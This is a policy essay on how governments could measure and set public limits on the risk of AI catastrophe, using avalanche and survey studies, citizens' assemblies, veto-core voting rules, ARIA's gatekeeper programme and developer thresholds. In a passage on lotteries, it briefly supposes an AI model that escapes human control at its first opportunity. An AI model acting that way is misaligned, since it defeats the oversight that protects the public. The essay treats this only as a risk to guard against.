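Swiss agencies give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1. Rheinberger and Bründl (2008), in *Standing in the Shoes of Hazard Managers*, tested whether the public wanted this. They asked 450 laypeople to imagine being a hazard manager who could protect only one of two roads from avalanches. The roads differed in how often fatal accidents happened and how many people they killed. Each person made three such choices, from which the researchers estimated an average exponent below 1.

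*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) reported two tasks involving between one and 100 deaths. Neither laypeople nor hazard experts were averse to large accidents in these tasks. Rheinberger and Treich, in their review, give the estimate from the road choices as 0.84.

Suppose avalanches kill one person every year on one road and five people every five years on another. Both roads average one death a year. With an exponent of 0.84, the second road's harm is 0.2 × 5^0.84, or 0.77, compared with 1 for the first, so a typical respondent would protect the first. The two would tie if the larger avalanche happened about every 3.9 years.

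In the other task, participants named the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researchers used each answer to build the next question. This produces a series of death tolls, each worse than the last by the same amount in the participant's judgment. If someone's series runs 10, 25, 45, the gaps are growing, so each extra death matters less to that person as the toll rises. Abrahamsson and Johansson had used the same method with Swedish hazard managers in 2006, and most of the managers' answers also implied an exponent below 1.

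Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies of choices about lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300.

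The count of thirteen somewhat overstates the evidence. Keller and Sarin, who account for two of the thirteen, asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and all but one person chose equal doses.

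Rheinberger and Treich count a preference for equal doses as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll slightly less predictable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference nobody would notice. Participants also nearly always preferred the option they considered fairer. They were almost certainly reacting to the unequal treatment of northerners and southerners.

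### Results that point the other way

In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether one person should die for certain to save 99 others, or all 100 should each face a 1 in 100 chance of dying. One hundred respondents chose the certain death, which rules out several people dying. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the shared risk.

In 1991, Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French officials. These officials were responsible for local safety, so they may have been thinking about their duties as well as the deaths.

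The result most relevant to AI comes from Itaoka and colleagues, who in 2006 asked people about electricity generation, including nuclear accidents that would kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents focused on how many people would die and paid little attention to how likely the accident was. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents more than road accidents because they have so little control over them. An AI catastrophe would probably feel more like a nuclear accident in this respect, so the Swiss results may not carry over.

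People's reasons may not carry over to AI either. Some of Rheinberger's participants said officials should answer for many small accidents, but attributed rare large ones to chance. That makes some sense for avalanches, but much less for an AI system whose developer had estimated the risk and released the system anyway.

### Refusing any deaths at all

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between two policies. The first would give everyone the same quality of life. The second would make most people better off and the rest worse off, and in one version the rest would die. The researchers started with a 1 in 2 chance of the bad outcome and lowered it in steps, as far as 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted the second policy. Respondents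 also made similar choices about medical treatment for themselves.

The version with deaths started from a bleak life of illness, loneliness and unemployment. As patients, typical respondents would accept a 1 in 5 chance of death for a somewhat better life, but not a 1 in 2 chance. As policymakers, they would accept 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10. Some refused the policy even when one person in a million would die.

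Respondents who refuse absolutely seem to object to sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. No finite weight can represent that refusal. It also differs from catastrophe aversion, because if one person in a million dies across a large country, the death toll is fairly predictable and the deaths needn't happen together. A survey about AI should therefore let people reject every option. If it only offered a choice between two risky systems, the researchers would mistake the objectors' answers for ordinary preferences about accident size.

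Analysts also have to decide how to count such answers, because a single infinite value makes the average infinite, while the median stays finite if fewer than half the answers are infinite. About 17% of Cooper and colleagues' respondents didn't finish all the choices, and some of them said they were uncomfortable deciding about deaths. Excluding people who didn't finish may make the public look more willing to accept deaths than it is.

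Respondents' political views were not significantly related to how much inequality they would accept in these choices, which should encourage a government that fears a partisan fight over the parameter.

### What AI surveys have measured

Most opinion polls about AI measure general attitudes. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) puts the majority in its title at 65% and reports that 25% of respondents saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years.

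These polls are useful to politicians, but they can't show how people weigh a catastrophe. Someone could say that AI creates more problems than it solves because they think disaster is likely, because they expect little benefit, or because they give large losses extra weight.

The 2025 Australian Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) did have people weigh a risk against benefits. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of the 933 respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This is far more cautious than Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, in which an extra 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33%.

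If we take "catastrophe" to mean that everyone dies, assume people have 40 years left on average, and ignore climate change and future generations, we can estimate the weight needed to refuse the offer. Accepting brings a 99% chance of gaining 20 years, an expected gain of 19.8 years, and a 1% chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 0.4. To refuse, someone would have to weight a year lost roughly 50 times as heavily as a year gained. For 8 billion deaths, that weight corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17.

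But people could refuse without using any such weight, because they care about future generations, doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or object to any gamble with other people's lives. Noetel's article also gives no death toll for a catastrophe, so respondents may have imagined different events.

SARA also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a risk-neutral person could easily support this seemingly very cautious choice. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the delay prevents 360 million expected deaths, or 36 million for each year of waiting. For the delay to cause more expected deaths than it prevents, AI would have to save more than 36 million lives a year, which is more than half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes.

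People demand more safety when a survey doesn't mention what they would give up for it. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. But when offered large benefits, about half didn't rule out a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times higher. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a flight lasts hours and an AI risk could build up over decades. Still, a government that made the aviation standard a legal limit because of the 94% figure would ignore what the same people said about trade-offs.

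None of these results measures the weight. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the number of deaths while keeping the benefit the same. Suppose people would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people, in return for a stated benefit. Researchers would then ask what chance of an accident that kills 10,000 they would accept, at most, for the same benefit. An answer of 1 in 100,000 implies a weight of 1, and an answer of about 1 in 160,000 implies 1.2.

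### Tiny chances, wording and scale

Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 160,000. In Manghi and Di Cagno's experiment, participants treated a 5% chance of a loss as if it were about 16%. Cooper and colleagues extrapolated from earlier research that a typical person might treat a 1 in 1,000,000 chance as if it were 1 in 500, although they found no tests of this pattern below 1%.

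Such mistakes can look like catastrophe aversion. Suppose someone is risk-neutral about deaths but can't tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance. To them, a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 deaths seems ten times worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths, though the expected deaths are equal. An analyst who used the true probabilities would conclude that this person has a weight of 2.

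Insensitivity to large numbers has the opposite effect. Rheinberger and Treich describe research on "psychophysical numbing", in which people hardly responded to the number of lives saved when many more were at risk. Someone who reacts much the same way to 1,000 deaths as to 10,000 will seem to have a low weight, even if they would say on reflection that every death matters equally.

The wording of a survey question can reverse the result. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, 22% chose it. Druckman later described the programmes by both deaths and survivors, and 43% chose the certain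 one.

An AI survey could test whether wording affects people's answers by describing the same risk to one group as a 1% chance of catastrophe and to another as a 99% chance of avoiding it. If the answers differed greatly, the government should publish both sets and not choose the one it preferred. The survey could also help people understand the probabilities. Cooper and colleagues showed respondents pictures of each probability and compared it with familiar risks, such as the 1 in 100 chance that a British adult aged 20 to 49 dies within ten years.

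Recent events also affect survey answers. After the Fukushima accident, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought an accident at the plant was much more likely than they had before, and found the risk less acceptable. A government that ran its only survey just after an AI accident might get a number that the public would no longer support two years later.

Extrapolation is the hardest of these problems to solve. Most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and the Swiss road choices involved between one and six deaths a year. With an exponent of 0.84, six deaths in one accident count as 4.5 separate deaths, and with 1.2 they count as 8.6. These counts differ by a factor of about 2, but for 8 billion deaths the factor is about 3,700. At 0.84, human extinction would count as only about 210 million separate deaths, and people's choices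 about which road to protect from avalanches don't show that they would agree to that.

The end of a civilisation also differs in kind from a road accident, because no later generations would recover from it. Researchers could ask separately about accidents that kill 100, 10,000 and a million people, and report a result for each size. Fitting one exponent to all the answers would hide any change in people's attitudes as the losses grow. Questions about extinction would still be hard to answer well, but the government wouldn't have to infer people's views on it from their answers about avalanches.

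### When the public disagrees with the rule

Swiss agencies used an exponent above 1, which gives large accidents extra weight, but Swiss citizens' choices implied an exponent below 1. Rheinberger observes that agencies add this weight to reflect society's aversion to large accidents. If so, evidence that society has no such aversion removes the reason for the extra weight.

An agency could still defend the extra weight by citing indirect damage that people in a survey are unlikely to think of, such as bankrupt insurers or closed courts. But it should then count that damage as part of the harm, as Høj recommended, instead of attributing the weight to the public.

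Governments also have to decide what to do about survey answers based on factual mistakes. The economist Paul Portney imagined a town called Happyville, whose residents would pay to remove a harmless substance from their water because they wrongly believe it causes cancer. Officials have good reason to correct this belief before spending the money. They don't have the same reason to override the public's view of whether 100 deaths together are worse than 100 separate deaths, because that view isn't a factual error.

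A survey answer combines beliefs about the odds with attitudes to the loss, and the two are hard to separate in practice. As a check, Cooper and colleagues adjusted the answers for the usual errors people make with tiny probabilities, which made people look less risk-averse. But they warn that it is bold to claim a statistical model describes voters' preferences better than the voters do. A government that makes such an adjustment should publish the raw result too. It could also explain the suspected mistake to some of the respondents and ask them again, to see whether they agree that it was a mistake.

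People may prefer to prevent many small accidents because they think it unfair to sacrifice a few individuals. A limit on individual risk would protect those individuals without changing how heavily a disaster counts. A lower exponent would make a disaster count for less even where everyone faced the same risk, so it is a poor way to address this concern.

For accidents that kill up to about 100 people, the evidence is good enough that a government should not claim public support for a weight above 1 unless its own survey finds that support. For an AI catastrophe that could kill millions, the government has no measured public weight to use. SARA's respondents were very cautious about a 1% risk, which is a reason to survey the public more carefully before allowing such a risk.

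## Deliberating on the limit and combining people's answers

Someone answering a survey has perhaps a minute to decide how much worse 10,000 deaths are than 1,000, and can't ask anyone what the question means. A deliberative process gives a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, several days to hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgement. The organisers then combine the group's answers into one limit, and different rules for combining them can produce different limits from the same answers.

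### Running a process on a risk limit

Drawing lots stops the organisers from picking people who agree with them, but most of the people drawn will say no. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly chosen this way at a Swiss technical university in November 2025. The national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to spend four days on AI. The organisers then drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

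Only about 2.5% of the people invited volunteered. University graduates made up a larger share of the volunteers than of all respondents, and people on the political right made up a smaller share. The weighted draw overcorrected for graduates, leaving them a smaller share of the assembly than of respondents. It did little to correct the underrepresentation of people on the right, who made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly.

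A group that matches the population on age and education could still be unusually cautious, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to give up two weekends to take part. To check for this, the organisers could include a few choices between accidents of different sizes in the recruitment questionnaire, and adjust the draw if the volunteers answer differently from everyone else.

Small groups also differ from the public by chance. If 60% of the public would accept a limit, fewer than half of a random group of 40 would accept it about 7% of the time. With 150 people, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If 5% of the public holds a view, about 13% of random groups of 40 would include no one who holds it. A government could run several groups in parallel to see whether they reach similar limits. Using several groups would also make it harder to dismiss the result as the opinion of 40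 people.

The group needs evidence about what harm each possible limit would prevent and what benefits it would rule out. It should hear the full range of expert estimates but need not decide which expert is right, since estimating the risk isn't its job. It seems safest to let supporters of a strict limit and supporters of a loose one each choose some of the witnesses, and to let the citizens call others.

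The question has to specify the event, the period and the systems it covers. For example, it could ask, "What is the highest yearly chance the law should allow of an accident that kills about 1,000 people, across all AI systems in the country?" The group could then answer the same question for 100,000 deaths, and comparing the two answers would show how much weight the group gives to larger accidents.

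The form the answer should take is less obvious. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) proposes a framework for policymakers in which participants grade how an AI system affects people's freedom in areas such as health and work, on a scale from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables", and keep a log of their arguments. It deliberately avoids numbers. That suits a broad discussion of whether a system is good for society, but a regulator can't check a company's risk estimate against a log of arguments.

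Few people have a feel for very small chances, so citizens would find it hard to come up with a probability themselves. A menu of about five limits, each with its expected consequences, would be easier to judge. Citizens could rank the limits and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, and the log could record their reasons. They should be free to mark all of them unacceptable.

### What deliberation on AI has produced so far

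None of the processes on AI described here produced a numerical risk limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and finds that no major jurisdiction has taken the regulatory action needed to set them.

Citizens have made judgements about risk in words. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that a US assembly agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's rights, even if it is "technically correct". According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), an Irish citizens' jury wanted strong legislation and AI that always works alongside humans. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with AI agents doing repetitive tasks but wary of them in high-risk medical and financial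 work. They became more open to these high-risk uses if a person had to give final approval.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports on an "alignment assembly", an online exercise run with OpenAI to find out which risks Americans most wanted companies to measure. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll about Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. In a deliberative poll, a larger sample answers survey questions and discusses the evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* covers a European panel for which AI was one topic among many.

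| Process | Participants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 | Eight days | Views on harm and responsibility |
| Alignment assembly with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 | Two weeks, online | A ranking of 136 statements |
| Irish jury on AI in healthcare, 2024 | 24 | September to December | 25 recommendations |
| US deliberative poll, 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | October | Opinions compared with control groups |
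| Forum on AI agents, India and US, 2025 | 503 | November | Views on agents' freedom to act |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Four days | 20 proposals |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 | Three sessions over three months | 23 recommendations |

These organisers were asking about other things, so the lack of a number doesn't show that citizens can't choose one. The Swiss participants chose their own five issues, which included jobs, copyright and education. None was about how much catastrophic risk to accept, even though 63% of respondents to the survey beforehand were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. A government that wants citizens to set a limit has to ask them for one directly.

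The organisers' choices also affect which answers can emerge. In the assembly with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements that people voted on. Participants still set the priorities, since they wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. But the organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Nobody could vote for that view, so the ranking can't show how many people shared it. Removing such statements may be reasonable when a company wants ideas for safety tests, but when a state is choosing a risk limit, refusing the risk is one of the possible answers.

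Experts may also steer a group. The Swiss participants ended with a more favourable view of AI after a professor from the institute that organised the event introduced the subject. They may simply have learned something. The participants rated the institute's neutrality at 9.8 on an 11-point scale, but that is weak evidence of whether they were steered, since people who have been steered skilfully wouldn't notice.

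Control groups help with part of this problem. The Stanford poll compared its participants with 273 other Americans and 67 other people from Colorado, which makes it easier to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of that month's news. But a control group doesn't show whether the evidence participants heard was slanted. To test that, a government could give two deliberating groups different witnesses. If both chose a limit near 1 in 100,000, critics would find it hard to argue that the witnesses had determined the result. If one chose 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million, the government would know that it hadn't yet found a stable public judgement.

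### What governments do with the result

Britain used deliberation to decide what to do with radioactive waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. In 2003 the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to recommend an option. Specialists scored the options against criteria such as safety, while the committee consulted citizens' panels and other groups about how much each criterion mattered. In 2006 it recommended burying the waste deep underground, in places where the local community was willing, and the government accepted the recommendation within months.

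Ministers appointed the committee's members instead of choosing citizens by lot, and the decision concerned a disposal method rather than a risk limit. The committee's separation of scores from weights is still a good model for AI. However, settling the disposal method nationally did not settle which community would consent to live near the waste. Two borough councils in Cumbria wanted to keep looking for a site there, but the county council voted in 2013 to withdraw, and the search there ended.

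A government may weaken citizens' proposals that it dislikes, as happened in France. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens chosen by lot. The convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, and the government weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours, but the law passed in 2021 set the figure at two and a half hours, which spared many routes. A government could similarly praise the principle behind the citizens' AI limit but change the number.

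Most processes on AI have promised less than Macron did. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results of its alignment assembly. The European Commission said its panel's proposals would inform its work. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) sets out milestones that organisations could use to move beyond such promises toward more democratic decisions about AI.

A limit set by a citizens' assembly alone would be hard to justify, because voters can't remove people chosen by lot. But if the government only promises to respond to the assembly's recommendation, it can say almost anything. A better rule would require the government to put the assembly's limit to a vote in parliament, unchanged and by a fixed date. Parliament could still reject it or choose another, but its members would have to do so openly.

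This may soon be a practical question. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in Britain. A permanent assembly could revisit a limit once its consequences became clearer.

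### ARIA's search for a societal risk curve

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has paid researchers to work directly on this problem. It is spending £59 million on a programme to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether other AI systems are safe enough to act. As with the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed, someone has to decide how much risk the gatekeeper should accept.

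ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025. It asked how best to elicit "societal risk curves", which would extend to AI the FN curves used in the nuclear industry. It also asked which voting or bargaining methods could deal with "irreconcilable differences" between people's goals and risk tolerances. ARIA set aside another £1 million for later work on the programme's effects on society.

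The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists six teams. Four of them work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information. The other two are closer to the question of a public limit. One, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation. The foundation's *Adoption* says it designs deliberative processes for writing formal safety specifications. The other, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, studies how to combine people's safety preferences and includes Jobst Heitzig, co-author of the human-power objective.

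Members of Brill's team have published several papers on combining judgements. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for where the public could have a say in building an AI system, starting with whether to build it. They note that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at a given stage, and think the public should set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. That council would also need a voting rule. An existing body with its own rules would have to choose it, and a parliament is the obvious candidate.

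Two other papers, one on consent and one on lotteries, are about finding options that a divided group can accept. Neither contains a risk curve obtained from the public, but both would help a government that had asked citizens about a menu of limits.

### When seven out of ten is not enough

Imagine ten citizens setting a limit on the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills about 1,000 people. Their options range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000.

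- Three cautious citizens always prefer a stricter limit and find anything looser than 1 in 100,000 unacceptable.
- Four moderate citizens prefer looser limits, because they value the benefits of AI, but would accept 1 in 100,000.
- Three permissive citizens also prefer looser limits and find anything stricter than 1 in 10,000 unacceptable.

Averaging gives the cautious citizens almost no influence. Three of the ten citizens accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, and the other seven accept up to 1 in 1,000. The average of their limits is about 1 in 1,400, which is about 70 times the risk the cautious citizens would accept. If one of those three refused any risk, the average would hardly change.

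An analyst could instead average the exponents, which gives about 1 in 4,000. With this method, however, a single refusal brings the result to zero, so one person could impose a ban on everyone. The choice between the two kinds of average therefore determines whether a refusal has almost no effect or decides the outcome. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, rules for combining preferences "encode different normative priorities".

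Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which ARIA funded, avoid averages. They ask which options deserve society's consent, given which ones each person accepts and how each person ranks them. Several options may pass, or none, and someone else then chooses among those that remain. They compare several rules, including these:

- **Approval threshold:** an option passes if at least a chosen share of people accept it, such as half.
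- **Disapproval veto core:** a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and it is near the bottom of all their rankings. The larger the group, the higher in the rankings it can block.
- **Approval-weighted veto core:** this works in the same way, but a group has more power to block an option that few people accept.

More exactly, take a group whose members all find an option unacceptable, and work out the share of the menu that every one of them prefers to it. Under the disapproval veto core, the group blocks the option if

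group size / number of voters > 1 − share of the menu they all prefer

The approval-weighted version changes only the first denominator:

group size / number who accept the option > 1 − share of the menu they all prefer

An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. The table applies these rules to the ten citizens, with an approval threshold of half.

| Limit | Accepted by | Share of the menu that all its opponents prefer | Approval threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
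|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 80% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 60% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 40% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 60% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 80% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The three loosest limits each have seven supporters, so an approval threshold doesn't distinguish between them. But the three cautious citizens all rank 1 in 1,000 last. They make up 0.3 of the voters, which is more than 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so they can block that limit under the disapproval veto core.

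Three of the ten people rank 1 in 10,000 second to last. They make up 0.3 of the group, and blocking it would take more than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The approval-weighted version divides by the seven people who accept the limit instead of by all ten, which gives about 0.43, just enough to block it. Only 1 in 100,000 passes all three tests. Its three opponents think it too strict, but they rank it in the middle.

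Under the disapproval veto core, the three cautious citizens can block 1 in 1,000 only because they agree. If one of them thought 1 in 10 million was even worse, the options that all three prefer to 1 in 1,000 would make up only 60% of the menu, and the three citizens could no longer block it.

The rules protect any minority, so they aren't automatically cautious. If seven citizens wanted very strict limits and three thought such limits would prevent valuable medical advances, the three could block the strictest limit in the same way. This seems a fair way to compromise. But anyone who thinks exposing people to a danger is worse than denying them a benefit will want a rule that treats loose and strict limits differently.

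A more practical weakness of the disapproval veto core is that it sets no minimum level of support. If an option's opponents disagree about what would be better, they can't join forces to block it. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on data that included political elections, priorities for kidney transplants and people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions. In all 60 kidney cases, the disapproval veto core let through an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. Typically, only 8% accepted the least popular option it let through. By contrast, in 50 of the 319 sets of AI answers, a simple majority threshold let through an option that a united minority should have been able to block.

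The approval-weighted version had neither fault, and mathematically it can't have either. An option needs the acceptance of at least half the voters to pass, while small minorities have little extra power. A united 10% of voters can always block the worst 10% of the menu under the first veto rule and the worst 11% under the second. For a united 40%, the figures are 40% and 67%. These faults did occur in tests on real disagreements, but none of the tests involved a limit on catastrophic risk, so we can't tell from them how often the faults would occur when people set one.

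Someone who refuses to accept any risk gets only partial protection. Under the disapproval veto core, one citizen out of ten can't block any of the five limits alone, however strongly that person objects. If all three cautious citizens rejected all five, the limit of 1 in 100,000 would have only four supporters left and would fail the approval-weighted test, so no limit would pass.

The law therefore has to say in advance what happens if no limit passes. If companies could then take any risk they liked, the cautious citizens' refusal would backfire. If the law instead banned the systems in question, those citizens would have a reason to claim that they rejected every limit, even if they could accept 1 in 100,000. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and leave strategic voting to later work.

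### Who writes the menu

The veto rules depend on the share of the menu that people prefer to an option, so whoever writes the menu can influence the result. Suppose the organisers add limits of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which nobody finds acceptable. The four limits that the cautious citizens prefer to 1 in 1,000 now make up only four-sevenths of the menu, so these citizens need a share of more than three-sevenths to block it. They have three-tenths under the disapproval veto core and exactly three-sevenths under the approval-weighted version, so 1 in 1,000 now passes both tests even though nobody has changed their mind. In effect, the minority has used up its veto on the two added limits, which would not have been chosen anyway.

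The organisers could remove every limit that nobody accepts before applying the rules. That would deal with this example, but a single supporter would be enough to keep an extreme limit on the menu. It would be better for the citizens to agree on the menu themselves, before they know how people are likely to vote.

Letting people pick from a continuous range doesn't avoid the problem. Under the disapproval veto core, three cautious citizens in ten can still block the loosest 30% of the range. If the range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, this rules out any limit looser than about 1 in 1,400 on a plain probability scale, or about 1 in 16,000 on a scale where each step is ten times the last. The second scale fits how regulators usually compare rare risks, but the organisers should state which one they are using before anyone votes.

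### Mixing options until everyone accepts

Sometimes no single option is acceptable to everyone, but a mixture of options is. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which three stakeholders score three options from 0 to 1. Each stakeholder would refuse anything that scores below their own minimum.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
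|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The second stakeholder rejects option 1, the third rejects option 2, and the first rejects option 3. The last column shows the average scores if option 1 has a 25% chance, option 2 a 60% chance and option 3 a 15% chance. All of these averages are above the minimum.

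An AI company could create such a mixture by splitting its users' requests between models. Choo and colleagues suggest sending 90% to a model that performs well but carries more risk, and 10% to a very robust one.

In their method for finding a mixture, each stakeholder answers only yes or no to a proposed mixture and never has to give a score. When someone says no, further questions locate that person's boundary, and the next proposal takes it into account. The process ends with either a mixture that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. If none exists, Choo and colleagues would change the options, for instance by adding safeguards, since further negotiation over the same ones would be pointless. Such a proof is useful to a public body, which might otherwise keep pressing the most reluctant group to give way.

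Mixing works best for frequent, minor harms. If two models make different kinds of mistakes and the company divides millions of requests between them, each stakeholder will experience something close to the average. With an irreversible catastrophe, stakeholders may experience only one outcome instead of an average.

Suppose a group will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and a new AI system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. The government could hold a lottery with a 1 in 10 chance of allowing the release. Before the draw, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, which the group accepts. But if the lottery allows the release, the group faces ten times the risk it was willing to take, with no later draws to make up for it. Its members would then have good reason to object, and the government could still stop the release.

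Dividing up the requests might not help either. If each request carries a tiny, independent risk, sending only a tenth of them to the dangerous model cuts a small total risk about tenfold. But if the danger is that the model will escape human control at its first good opportunity, a tenth of the requests may be enough to give it one.

The method also assumes an answer to the question the public is supposed to decide, because Choo and colleagues judge a lottery by its average score. Someone who dislikes gambling with those scores doesn't fit their model. The third stakeholder has an 85% chance of a score of 0.2 and a 15% chance of a score of 1. Under the simple version of Buchak's formula, which squares the chance of the better outcome, a single draw is worth 0.2 + 0.15² × 0.8, or about 0.22, which is below the minimum of 0.3. A stakeholder who was cautious in Buchak's sense would therefore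 reject it.

An absolute refusal does fit the model. A stakeholder who scores every safe option 1 and the dangerous one 0 can set the minimum at 1, which makes any mixture that includes the dangerous option unacceptable. A government could give everyone the same protection by requiring each option to meet the public's limit on catastrophe before it can enter a mixture. Mixing could still help settle disagreements about lesser harms, such as how often a system makes correctable mistakes.

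## Turning a public limit into requirements for developers

Suppose parliament has adopted a ceiling of 1 in a million a year on the chance of a defined AI catastrophe. A developer can't apply that figure directly, because it covers the whole industry and no test of an AI model produces a yearly chance of catastrophe. Officials have to translate the ceiling into something that engineers can measure and inspectors can check.

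In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI propose a way to turn a public limit into requirements for developers. They start from society's total risk tolerance for AI systems, which they think regulators should set through a democratically legitimate process. They then use a model of how the harm could happen to turn this tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair sets a level of ability and how good a system's safeguards must be once it reaches that level.

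### Defining the harm

The law has to define the catastrophe clearly enough that people could agree afterwards whether it had happened. One possible definition is "an event that kills 1,000 or more people within a year and would not have happened without help from an AI system". This wording leaves out an attack that would have happened anyway but that AI made ten times deadlier, and it leaves out harm that builds up over decades.

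Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold can also refer to an earlier event, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of that event is easier to estimate because fewer things have to go wrong first, but officials have to connect it to the public limit. If one acquisition in 50 would lead to 1,000 deaths, a limit of 1 in a million on the probability of those deaths becomes a limit of 1 in 20,000 on the probability of an acquisition.

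In the long term, Campos and colleagues would express the risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which would bring back a weight of 1 without anyone having chosen it. A government that has chosen a different weight should either set a separate probability ceiling for each size of accident or apply its exponent to severity before multiplying.

### Dividing the total

If ten developers have five systems each and share the ceiling equally, the limit is 1 in 10 million a year for each developer and 1 in 50 million a year for each of the 50 systems. Adding up the shares gives the right total as long as the systems fail independently.

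The systems may not fail independently. Suppose the same trick gets past the safeguards of all 50, so that they fail together or not at all. The yearly chance of any failure is then 1 in 50 million, and the industry looks 50 times safer than the law requires. But if each system would cause its own disaster with 1,000 deaths, the shared flaw kills 50,000 people at once. The expected number of deaths is the same as with independent failures, but at a weight of 1.2 the harm is about 2.2 times as bad. When systems share a flaw, equal shares are therefore too strict if the systems would all contribute to the same disaster, and too lenient if their disasters add up and the public is averse to catastrophe.

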